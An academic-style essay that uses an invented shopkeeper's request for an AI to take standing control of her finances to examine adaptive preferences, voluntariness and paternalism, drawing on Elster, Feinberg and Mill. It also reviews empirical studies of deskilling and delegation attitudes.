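# Adaptive preferences from reliance on AI, and whether a wish to hand over more control is voluntary

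## The question, the terms and a worked case

An adaptive preference is one that someone forms because of which options are available, rather than because of what the options are like. In the standard example, from the political theorist Jon Elster, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that he did not want them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum and others used the idea to ask how much weight to give the stated wants of people who have adjusted to having little. A newer application concerns reliance on artificial intelligence. Someone who has let an AI do a task for years may lose the skill to do it, and may then ask the AI to take over more. Does such a request have the authority that requests usually have, and what may the AI do if there is reason to doubt that it does?

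An AI may usually do something if its principal, the person on whose behalf and instructions it acts, asks it to. If she asks it to pay a bill from her account, for example, her request makes the payment permissible. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave one reason to defer to such choices. What a person voluntarily chooses is probably desirable to him, or at least endurable, so his choice is evidence of what is good for him. Joel Feinberg, the American philosopher whose work is the starting point for most later writers on the subject, gave another reason. He wrote that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else" (quoted in Arneson, *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*), and so that person must decide what becomes of it, for better or worse.

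Both reasons look less secure once the AI's earlier help has shaped the want. If the AI treats the request as evidence of what is good for the person, it is partly observing the effects of its own work. And if the request has authority because it is the person's own, the AI's influence raises the question of how far it is her own. But every want has a history. A client who trusts her accountant after ten years of good service gives instructions shaped by that service, and nobody thinks they are void. So influence alone cannot be the problem, and the question is what else, if anything, would be.

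### Ines

Ines owns a small shop. She has no business partner, and nobody else lives on its income. For years she did the accounts and invested the shop's earnings herself. Three years ago she began letting an AI do both. It reconciles the bank statements, prepares the tax return and moves her savings between funds, and each month it sends her a summary, which she approves. She has noticed that she can no longer do these things herself. She would not know where to begin with a box of receipts, and she could not say whether a fund in the summary was a good choice.

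She now asks the AI to take standing authority over the accounts and the investments. It would decide without asking her or giving her summaries to review, and undoing the arrangement would take months and cost a good deal of money. Her reasons are that the AI does the work better than she would and that her monthly approval serves no purpose, since she cannot tell a good summary from a bad one.

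The details rule out some easier cases. The money is hers, so harm to others is not at issue. She is competent to run her own affairs. She knows the AI's record, what she has forgotten how to do, and how hard the arrangement would be to undo. She is calm, nobody is pressing her, and the idea did not come from the AI. Oddly, though, her reason is true only because of the reliance she now wants to extend, so her approval means less than it would have three years ago.

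Ines is invented, but a similar case is documented. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studies an accounting firm that had relied for years on the automated functions of its software. When the firm switched to a less automated product, its accountants could not carry out one of their accounting processes. In a later summary of the case, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought the automated software highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on his team's complacency. He may well have been right, since a firm can lose a skill and still be better off, but he was also judging after it had become hard to do without the software. The important difference is that Ines knows she has lost skill, whereas workers and managers can both fail to notice this kind of loss. If she did not know, her request would rest on a factual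 mistake, which is a more familiar problem.

### Where delegation ends

Reliance means regularly letting an AI do a task, or make a judgement, that one could otherwise do or make. In her first month with the AI Ines relied on it in this sense, and she could have taken the work back on any evening she liked. Dependence is reliance that has become costly or impossible to end. Ines is dependent now, because ending the arrangement would mean months of relearning or the fees of a human accountant. (Dependence does not require a loss of skill. A perfectly able bookkeeper depends on her software if all her records sit in a format that no other program can open.)

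Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire one, because a tool does the work instead. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues prefer "skill erosion", since "deskilling" also names the management strategy of shifting work to cheaper and less skilled labour. They divide skill into declarative knowledge (knowing facts) and procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). Ines has lost some of each. She no longer remembers which expenses the shop may deduct, and she no longer knows how to find out why the till and the bank records don't match. If a tax rule changed last year and she never learned the new one, that is also deskilling.

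None of these terms implies criticism. If cars are automatic, nobody needs to regret losing the ability to change gears by hand. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) give the example of a coder who loses some of her ability to write code unaided, which may not be a problem if she and the AI together write better code than she once wrote alone. They worry much more about people losing autonomy in decision-making and control over their own values. Ines has handed over both routine tasks and decisions that involve her values. Reconciling a bank statement is close to mental arithmetic, but an investment decision depends partly on how much risk she is willing to bear and what she wants the money for.

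Reliance, dependence and deskilling describe what has already happened to Ines. She would surrender control if she handed over decisions in a way that is hard to review or hard to take back. How much work the AI does is a poor guide to whether this has happened. The survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which put 45 scenarios from nine areas of life to adults, found that people distinguish how much of the task the AI carries out, how closely the person and the AI work together, how far the AI leads, and who has final authority, rather than placing delegation on one scale from human work to full automation. In open answers, many accepted an AI doing a large part of a task so long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Respondents who had already used AI for a task also tended to want more of it automated. That fits Ines's case, but a correlation cannot show whether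 using AI increased the wish for automation or resulted from it.

By this standard Ines's present arrangement is still ordinary delegation. The AI does nearly everything, but she sees a summary and can say no. Duration makes no difference either. A ten-year mandate would be delegation if she could cancel it at any time, while even a one-month power would be a small surrender if she could neither inspect nor stop it. Deskilling complicates her case because it has already weakened her ability to do both. She can read the summary but cannot assess it, and she can dismiss the AI but cannot easily replace it. The standing authority would formally remove powers that she has already partly lost in practice. One may conclude that she would be giving up very little, or that she has been moving towards surrender for some time without deciding to.

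Mill's discussion of slavery contracts helps to explain why it matters that a decision can be reversed. He wrote in *On Liberty* that life constantly requires people to consent to limits on their freedom, but not to give it up. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty in one act, so his staying is no longer evidence that he wants to stay. The same reasoning applies, on a far smaller scale, to Ines. Each month that she could cancel but does not is new evidence that the arrangement suits her. Under standing authority, she would give no such evidence after the day she agrees.

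Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Mill thought it applied far beyond slavery and that almost every engagement should leave some liberty to withdraw, but he made a possible exception for engagements about money, such as Ines's. Feinberg was more permissive. On Arneson's account of his view, a person's authority over her life includes the authority to waive some or even all of her future freedom.

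### Voluntary choice and two kinds of paternalism

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and a person can have one without being able to give reasons for it. Autonomy is the ability to decide and act on values that are in a significant sense one's own. Buijsman and colleagues divide it into competence, which includes capacities such as planning and self-control, and authenticity, which requires that the values really be the person's own. Voluntariness is the degree to which a single choice is the chooser's own, free of defects such as ignorance, pressure or a lack of acceptable alternatives. An autonomous person can make an involuntary choice. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg describes a man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, believing it is table salt. Nothing is wrong with the man's values or his ability to reason, but he does not choose to eat arsenic.

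Feinberg calls a risk fully voluntary when the person taking it knows all the relevant facts and is under no coercion or compulsion. Neurotic compulsion, misinformation, excitement, clouded judgement and immature or defective reasoning all make a choice less voluntary. Most choices are partly voluntary, and in his later work he held that how voluntary a choice must be to count as voluntary enough depends on what is at stake.

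The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only in the belief that this will make them better off or serve their interests or values. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a bridge that is known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an officer or a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. Mill sees no real infringement of liberty in this, because liberty is doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others may then warn him but not hold him back, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think.

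Feinberg built his distinction between soft and hard paternalism on this example. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism permits interference even with the sufficiently voluntary choice of a competent adult. If the man on the bridge knows about the rotten planks and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let go of his arm, but a hard paternalist may keep holding it.

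Feinberg wrote of "weak" and "strong" paternalism in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, which reprints a 1971 article, and adopted "soft" and "hard" in *Harm to Self* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "weak" and "strong" for a different distinction, between interfering with a person's means and interfering with her ends. Feinberg was also writing about what a state may forbid by criminal law. An AI that declines a shopkeeper's request does not threaten her with criminal punishment, and it is debatable whether declining interferes with her liberty at all.

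Three short conversations in Feinberg show where soft paternalism ends and hard paternalism begins. In each, a patient asks his doctor for a drug and the doctor replies that it will harm him. In the first, the patient wrongly denies this. If he took the drug, he would not be doing what he believes he is doing, so stopping him protects him from ignorance. In the second, he answers that he wants the harm. This is so strange that others may presume something is wrong with him and stop him until evidence shows that his choice is voluntary. In the third, which Feinberg finds the most troublesome, he accepts the risk because the pleasure is worth it to him. If the drug gave an hour's mild euphoria and then a violent death, others could again presume that his choice was not voluntary. If it were harmful in the way tobacco is, the state might warn, tax and persuade, but an outright ban would be hard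 paternalism, because it would replace the patient's judgement of what is worthwhile with the state's.

Ines most resembles the third patient, because she does not dispute the facts and thinks the bargain is a good one. The smoker is also a useful comparison, because his wish for another cigarette, like her wish to hand over more control, is partly a result of past use. Feinberg's assessment of the smoker depends on what the smoker knows about the risks.

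### Three questions

The first question about Ines is whether her preference is adaptive. That depends on whether she came to favour standing authority because she could no longer do the work herself, or because she compared the two and liked standing authority better. The second question is whether her choice is voluntary. On Feinberg's account, that depends on what she knows when she chooses and whether anything is forcing her or clouding her judgement. The third is whether anyone, including the AI, may act on a doubt about either.

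An adaptive preference does not always make a choice involuntary, and it is not always justified to set aside an involuntary choice. Ines's want might be entirely adaptive and her choice still have none of the defects on Feinberg's list, which does not cover how a want came about. Whether it should is disputed. A choice can also have one of these defects without an adaptive preference. A different Ines might have kept all her skills, always found bookkeeping dull, and asked for the same arrangement, wrongly believing she could cancel it with a click. Her preference would not be adaptive, but she would be wrong about what she was agreeing to, much like the man with the arsenic.

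Whether a choice is voluntary also doesn't settle whether others may interfere with it. Feinberg held that even substantially nonvoluntary choices deserve protection unless there is good reason to think them dangerous. A drunk, for example, may walk home along a safe road. Arneson argues that the principled case against hard paternalism fails, and that overriding a fully voluntary choice can sometimes be acceptable or even required. On the soft view, doubt about whether a choice is voluntary can be enough to justify interference, so the officer who seizes the man on the bridge acts rightly even if the man turns out to have known everything, because the officer could not tell. The justification needed also depends on the kind of intervention. Mill allowed advice and persuasion in every case, and asking Ines a question, imposing a week's delay and refusing outright would need quite different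 grounds.

The value of judgement gives reasons both to refuse Ines's request and to grant it. Feinberg objects to paternalism partly because adults who lose the right to choose for themselves soon lose the power to choose well. Ines has lost some of that power even though no one took the right from her. Refusing her request would treat her somewhat like a child, but granting it would mean she never used that power again.

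## How relying on AI changes skills, beliefs and wants

Ines says the AI does her accounts better than she would. That may have been false three years ago. It could have become true because the AI improved or because she got worse, and only her decline would be a result of relying on the AI.

Reliance on AI can make a person want to rely on it more in at least four ways. Her skill may decay, so that she really does get worse results alone. Her beliefs about how good she or the AI is may change, accurately or not. She may come to care less about being in charge. Or she may start to find working without the AI unpleasant, even if she can still do it well. Several of these can happen at once, but they matter in different ways when judging a request to hand over more control. Ines has a sensible reason to delegate if she has lost the skill, but if she only thinks she has, spending a weekend sorting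 receipts herself might change her mind. The evidence is much better for some of these changes than for others.

### Losing the skill

The most direct evidence that experienced people lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the colon for precancerous growths called adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres used the AI on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the centres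 introduced the AI and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of centres that never got the AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested workload as a possible cause in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may miss more. It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), though these are rare enough that a real difference could be hard to detect.

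*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, found no significant loss of skill. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Among the six experienced doctors, it stayed between 26.7% and 28.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases.

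Both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days while still using the AI on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. But their trial may also have missed a loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven were gaining ordinary experience over the roughly two years of the trial, which could hide a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance does not yet establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right, and the same caution applies to the Norwegian result.

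Neither study closely matches Ines's case. A doctor with a polyp detector still steers the instrument and looks at the screen, so he practises most of the skill every day, whereas Ines has not reconciled a bank statement in three years. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies closer to her field. In one, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do tasks unaided. In another, auditors who had mostly worked with audit support software were less able to perform audit tasks than auditors of similar experience who had not. The first study relies on self-reports, and the second compares people who may have differed in other ways.

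Randomised experiments avoid that problem, but so far they mostly concern people practising or learning a skill over minutes rather than years. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) set online participants a series of fraction problems and gave some participants GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, with 305 people analysed, those who had used the AI condition solved 57% of the final problems, against 74% for the others. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, and the AI helped weak participants pass that filter. When they repeated the experiment with an unaided pretest,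 analysing 585 people, the AI group solved 71% and the others 77%, a smaller but still statistically significant gap.

How people used the AI seems to matter a good deal. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. But this is weak evidence that the type of use caused the difference, because participants chose how to use the AI. The few who had it and ignored it did best, at 89%. Ignoring the AI is unlikely to have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although the groups had looked similar in the pretest.

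In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a larger effect in a smaller sample. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to all of them, and gave half an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower and was not significantly faster on the tasks on average. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. People also need to be able to find errors to supervise an AI, so the ability that suffered most is the one they need for oversight.

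Their screen recordings show the same contrast between uses. Four people who left all the coding to the AI finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions took about 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two who had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. Still, Shen and Tamkin expect greater losses with AI agents like the one Ines has, which don't even require users to work out what to ask.

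Not every experiment found a loss of skill. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who learned programming with Codex, an early code generator, did about as well without it as those who had learned unaided, including a week later. During training they also had to modify code by hand after writing it with the AI, which may have kept them practising, though Codex was also much weaker than current tools. Overall, the experiments suggest that people perform worse unaided when the AI has taken over the difficult part of a task, and that the loss is smaller or absent when they still do that part themselves. If so, Ines's arrangement, in which she only approves, is close to the worst for keeping a skill.

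But losing a skill doesn't necessarily make someone want to rely on AI. The two colonoscopy teams measured growths found, but not whether doctors whose unaided detection had fallen wanted the AI switched on every day.

### Misjudging oneself and the AI

A person who loses a skill without noticing sees no new reason to hand more over to AI. People's beliefs about their own ability and the AI's therefore matter, and using AI can affect both beliefs.

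Shaw and Nave, in a 2026 working paper from the Wharton School, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgement. In ordinary cognitive offloading, the tool supports a judgement that the person still makes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their results as showing that accurate AI advice improved people's performance, while faulty advice made it worse than having no AI. Consulting the AI also raised people's confidence, even when it led them to the wrong answer.

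*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports further evidence from an experiment in which people who received AI advice became less willing to admit that they did not know an answer, although they stood to gain from being accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and they say that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right. This limit is important because if an adviser is right nineteen times in twenty, taking its answer instead of saying "I don't know" is often sensible.

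These findings concern confidence in an answer that the AI has helped to produce. People's confidence in their ability to manage alone may fall. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI. They call this metacognitive deskilling, where metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. Someone may feel surer than before with the AI and less sure than before without it, and both feelings give her a reason to use it more.

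Lower confidence can also be accurate. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had the AI reported learning less than the others did, and they also scored lower on the quiz. Ines, too, seems to be right about what she can no longer do. So evidence that AI use lowers people's confidence does not show that they are mistaken about their abilities. Showing that would require comparing what they believe they can do with what they can do, both before and after using AI.

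Beliefs about the AI are harder to correct. Buijsman and colleagues point out that people can tell when most tools are failing. A broken shovel looks and feels broken, and a radiologist can see that a patient has moved during a scan. An AI's wrong answer usually looks just like its right ones, so the user has to judge it by a general impression of how reliable the AI is.

Reliance can also reduce trust, if people notice the AI's mistakes. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, the survey of 45 scenarios, cites older research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake became less willing to use it, even though it still outperformed humans. A bookkeeper who sees the AI misclassify an expense may trust it less. Ines has lost the skill to spot that mistake, so it gives her no reason to trust the AI less, even if the AI is unreliable. General training about AI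 may not make up for this loss of skill, since Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by the AI's errors.

### Caring less about being in charge

Buijsman and colleagues make the most developed argument that AI can change what people value. They focus on domain-specific autonomy, a person's capacity to govern herself within a particular area of skill, such as medicine or finance. She can lose it in one area and keep it everywhere else. Deskilling threatens this autonomy because a person who can no longer judge decisions in her field cannot tell whether they serve her aims. She could also keep all her skill and still become less autonomous if her aims changed in the wrong way.

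People's values change throughout their lives, and this is usually fine. Buijsman and colleagues propose that for a change to be authentic, the person must at least be able in principle to become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot ask whether it fits her deeper commitments. They argue that AI support can shift a user's beliefs and attitudes without her noticing, and that over years such shifts may add up to values that are not her own. They consider this worse than losing a skill, because people tend to notice when they lack a skill and can sometimes relearn it. A change in values is harder to detect, and anyone who tries to reverse it must choose between two sets of values, both of which she now partly holds.

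The experiments that Buijsman and colleagues cite show that unnoticed influence can outlast the use of an AI, at least for a short time. In one, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that the researchers had biased towards one side. The writers tended to adopt its slant, and still leaned that way when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it did not. In another, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making more errors than others when they later worked without it. Buijsman and colleagues say openly that they are only postulating a slow build-up of such influence over years. They also note that philosophers agree on little about what makes a change in values authentic. Friends, jobs and cities change people's values without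 their noticing too. The condition requires only that the person could become aware of the change, and it is not obvious why that should be harder when the cause is an AI.

These experiments have a more basic gap in Ines's case, because neither measured how much people care about deciding for themselves. They measured an opinion about social media and errors in reading images, and a person could absorb an AI's opinions while insisting just as firmly on having the final word. Some surveys suggest that people still care. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites a 2025 poll by the Pew Research Center in which a majority of US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. It also cites a study of 844 work tasks. For nearly half of them, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary. But these figures describe whole populations at one time, so they cannot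 show whether the heaviest users care less than they once did.

It is also easy to mistake other changes for a change in values. Ines says that her monthly approval serves no purpose. She may no longer mind who runs her finances, or she may mind as much as ever but think that approving summaries she cannot assess gives her no real control. In the second case her values are the same, but the available arrangement serves them less well than before. No study described so far could distinguish these two cases, and a questionnaire that only asked her how much control she wanted would probably confuse them.

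### Finding the work unpleasant without AI

Someone may keep her skill, judge it correctly and still value being in charge, yet come to find doing the task alone miserable. The closest experimental evidence is on how often people give up. Liu and colleagues let participants skip any problem without penalty and treated skipping as a sign of low persistence. In their first experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for those who never had it. In the second, which addressed the problem of exclusions, the rates were 10% and 7%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Participants in that experiment who had used the AI to get answers skipped 13%, significantly more than the comparison group, but they chose to use it that way rather than being assigned to.

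Liu and colleagues suspect that instant answers lead people to expect instant answers, so that ordinary effort begins to feel like an obstacle. This is plausible, but skipping is an imperfect test of it, because a person may skip a problem that she finds tedious or one that she cannot do. The AI group was also worse at solving the problems, and participants did not have to say how unpleasant the work felt. The researchers do control for the effect of losing a sidebar. In the second experiment, the comparison group also had one, with solutions they had already seen, and lost it before the final problems.

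Shen and Tamkin accidentally found a different sign of reluctance to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. All had used AI coding tools before. This suggests that some people will break an explicit rule to avoid working unaided, but their motive is uncertain. They were paid crowd workers, so they may have wanted to save time rather than dreaded the work. In the main study, which used screen recordings to enforce the rule, the group without AI found the task harder than the group with it, but both reported high enjoyment.

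Buijsman and colleagues mention stronger reports from research on Replika, an AI companion app, in which some users said they could not go for a walk without it. But companion apps meet emotional needs that bookkeeping software does not, and a product designed to foster dependence would raise a separate issue about consent. For practical tasks such as Ines's, the evidence that going without AI becomes unpleasant is still weak.

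### What people want to hand over

Most of the research so far measures what happens to people, so what they will want can only be guessed from it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* measures directly what people want. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults with some experience of AI considered nine tasks, each from a different area of life. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). The researchers then looked for what was associated with higher ratings, controlling for factors such as age, income, trust in the AI and the area of life.

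People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, by 0.16 points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.25). People who worried that automating the task would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted it to do less, by 0.08 points for each step on a five-step scale of worry. Both differences are modest compared with trust in the AI, where each step went with wanting 0.47 points more. How often someone used language models in general made no significant difference, so the wish for more automation seems to be linked to experience of AI in the particular task rather than a general liking for AI. On personal finance, the area closest to Ines's case, respondents wanted the AI to do everything in 17% of answers and nothing at all in nearly 19%.

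The 0.16 points may not be an effect of reliance, because each person reported past use and present wishes at the same time. Two shopkeepers might both use AI for their books and want to hand over the rest. One always hated bookkeeping and got the AI for that reason, so the wish led to the use. The other began to want more only after using it for a year. Both would have given the same answers. Something else may also have caused both the use and the wish. For example, a shopkeeper with a new baby may start using AI and want to delegate more because she is short of time.

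Suppose, though, that use did come first for everyone. There would still be two very different explanations. A person who uses an AI for a year may find out that it is careful, cheap and better than she is, and want more of it because she has learned something true. Or she may lose the skill, find that the AI is now her only practical option, and come to want what she would have to accept anyway. The survey did not test anyone's skills, so it cannot separate learning from adaptation. (A later test, whether the wish would survive if the skill came back at no cost, is an attempt to do so.)

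Two details of the analysis make the 0.16 points harder to interpret. The researchers held trust constant, which is sensible if trust is just one way people differ. But if using an AI builds trust, and trust leads people to want more automation, then holding trust constant removes part of the effect of use, and 0.16 points is too low an estimate of the full effect. The researchers also counted people who had never done a task as people who had not used AI for it, so the comparison is partly between those who know the task and those who don't, whatever their history with AI.

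The sample is also skewed. About 62% of respondents had a positive view of AI, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. The survey admitted only people who had used AI, so it excluded anyone who had avoided it for fear of becoming dependent.

### Following the whole chain

The best-supported step between reliance and a request like Ines's is the first, in which people who let an AI do the work then do worse without it. Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin assigned the AI at random, so it probably caused the worse performance in their experiments, at least over an hour or less. Experiments also support some changes in belief, mostly with an AI that gives wrong answers. There is only indirect evidence that reliance changes how much people value control or makes them uncomfortable without AI. For the last step, from any of these changes to a wish for more AI,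 the evidence is a correlation measured at one time. None of these studies follows the same people from their first use of an AI to a decision about handing over control.

A study that did so could begin with people who still do the work themselves, such as shopkeepers who keep their own books. The researchers would first test how well each shopkeeper can do it unaided, and ask how well she thinks she does, how reliable she thinks an AI would be and how she feels about the work. They would also need to measure, independently of her skill, how much she values being in charge. They could ask how much money she would want for giving up a veto if the results would be equally good either way.

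They would then assign people at random to an AI that does everything, an AI that explains and leaves the work to them, or no AI, and repeat the measurements for a year or more. The group without AI is essential because skills and opinions change over a year anyway. Some tests of unaided work should take place while people are still using the AI and others some weeks after they stop, since this difference in timing may explain why the Polish and Norwegian doctors differed. At the end, each person would make a real choice between an arrangement they could cancel at any time and one that would be hard to undo.

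Even this would not show which route led to the choice. If the group whose AI did everything lost skill and also chose to hand over more, the lost skill might have caused the choice, or a year of good results might have caused both. To find out, the researchers would have to intervene again before the choice. They could retrain some randomly chosen participants until they regained their old skill, and give others an accurate record of the AI's successes and failures. If retraining reduced the wish to hand over control, the lost skill was probably part of the reason for it. If only the record reduced it, mistaken beliefs were the more likely cause. Retraining would also raise people's confidence and perhaps make the work more pleasant, so the experiment could not fully separate the effect of skill from the effects of confidence and enjoyment.

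Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and the researchers would be asking some people to risk losing a skill their income depends on. They would also have to make sure that the group without AI did not use it. Shen and Tamkin could not ensure this for even an hour until they began recording people's screens.

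## Elster's account and how to tell adaptation from learning

Ines asked the AI to take over after she lost a skill. Her request may not be an adaptive preference on Elster's account, though it looks like a textbook case. Elster described people whose wants change because something is out of reach, but a person who loses an option can choose differently while still wanting the same things.

### The fox and the grapes

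Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable. A fox, close to starving, sees ripe grapes high on a trellis. He wants them but cannot reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine asks whether this wasn't better than complaining.

On Elster's account, the fox's discovery that he cannot have the grapes causes him to value them less, until he no longer wants them. He never decides to think less of the grapes and doesn't know why he does. He ends up with everything he wants, although the grapes are as sweet as before and he has learned nothing about how they taste. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the change as a reaction to cognitive dissonance, which here means the pain of having a desire that one cannot fulfil.

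Elster used the fable against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, yet these utilitarians would have to say that he loses nothing by going without. In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes*, Richard Holton adds that if people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not help anyone choose between policies. Similarly, if Ines would become content with any arrangement she could not easily leave, her contentment next year will be poor evidence that she chose well.

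### What Elster distinguishes from adaptation

Character planning is Elster's name for deliberately shaping one's wants to fit what is possible, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend, and he thought it could be good for a person's autonomy. Holton writes that the fox "is no Buddhist", because he has fooled himself about the grapes rather than worked to free himself from desire. Ines would be planning her character if she noticed that she still minded not running her own finances, decided that minding did her no good, and tried to care more about the rest of the shop. Elster also thought that in adaptation people tend to downgrade what they can't have, often more than necessary, while in character planning they tend to upgrade what they can have.

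In precommitment, a person changes her options but not her wants. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that he will want to follow the sirens. If Ines knew that she sold her investments in a panic whenever markets fell, she might want to give the AI standing authority because it would be hard to undo. That is not her reason, but precommitment and adaptation can occur together. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, discusses Elster's example of a soldier who asks for a posting to the front. The soldier may only want to put himself in combat, or he may also hope that combat will make him braver. Ines could likewise grant standing authority for convenience and then, finding that she couldn't easily leave, come to believe that only fools do their own accounts.

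Addiction differs from adaptation because the thing desired mostly explains the desire. Nicotine makes smokers want more nicotine even when they could have anything else, whereas people who adapt settle for whatever is available. Ines would be closer to addiction if she could still do the books well but found a month without the AI unbearable.

Learning is the hardest to separate from adaptation. Someone who moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city may have learned what city life is like or just got used to it. Elster proposed checking whether the change reverses. If she moves back and soon prefers the village again, she had adapted to wherever she was, because she should still know in the village anything she learned in the city. Mongin finds the distinction between habit and learning relevant but sketchy, since it seems to require a theory of a divided self that Elster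 does not supply.

Elster also tried to state the point formally, tentatively proposing a condition that autonomous preferences should meet. If someone strictly prefers *x* to *y* with one set of options available, she should not strictly prefer *y* to *x* merely because the set has changed. Mongin shows that this condition conflicts with one of Elster's own examples, about people who live through the Industrial Revolution. At first they prefer industrial society to what they have. Once they are in it, they can see that a fairer industrial society would be possible, and this makes them think less of the one they got, so they now rank it below the old way of life. Elster counts this reversal as a gain in autonomy, but it violates his condition. People can therefore reverse a ranking because they see more than they used to, so a reversal alone does not prove that they have adapted.

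### An explanation that has to stay hidden

Elster thought that adaptation damages autonomy but character planning does not, although in both cases a person's wants change because her options are limited. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three possible differences between them in Elster's book and rejects all three.

Elster describes adaptation as a "purely causal process", whereas character planning is deliberate. But a deliberate plan also causes the change it aims at. He also says that adaptation happens unconsciously. Most preferences form that way, though, and it would be odd to say that people lack autonomy in wanting dinner because they did not consciously make themselves hungry. Finally, Elster suggests that drives shape preferences in adaptation, whereas in character planning a person's preferences about her own preferences shape them. Colburn answers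 with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to be an obedient wife, and this wish leads her, without noticing, to suppress her desire not to wash the dishes. Her preference about her own preferences has shaped what she wants, yet she does not seem autonomous. Her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society that leaves her few other options.

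Colburn thinks Elster got into this difficulty because he never defined autonomy. Elster treated it as whatever remains after removing the wants produced by sour grapes and similar mechanisms, which makes it circular to say that sour grapes are bad because they damage autonomy. Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Other people and circumstances may influence that decision, but not covertly. He calls an influence covert if it explains the person's commitment only while she is unaware of it.

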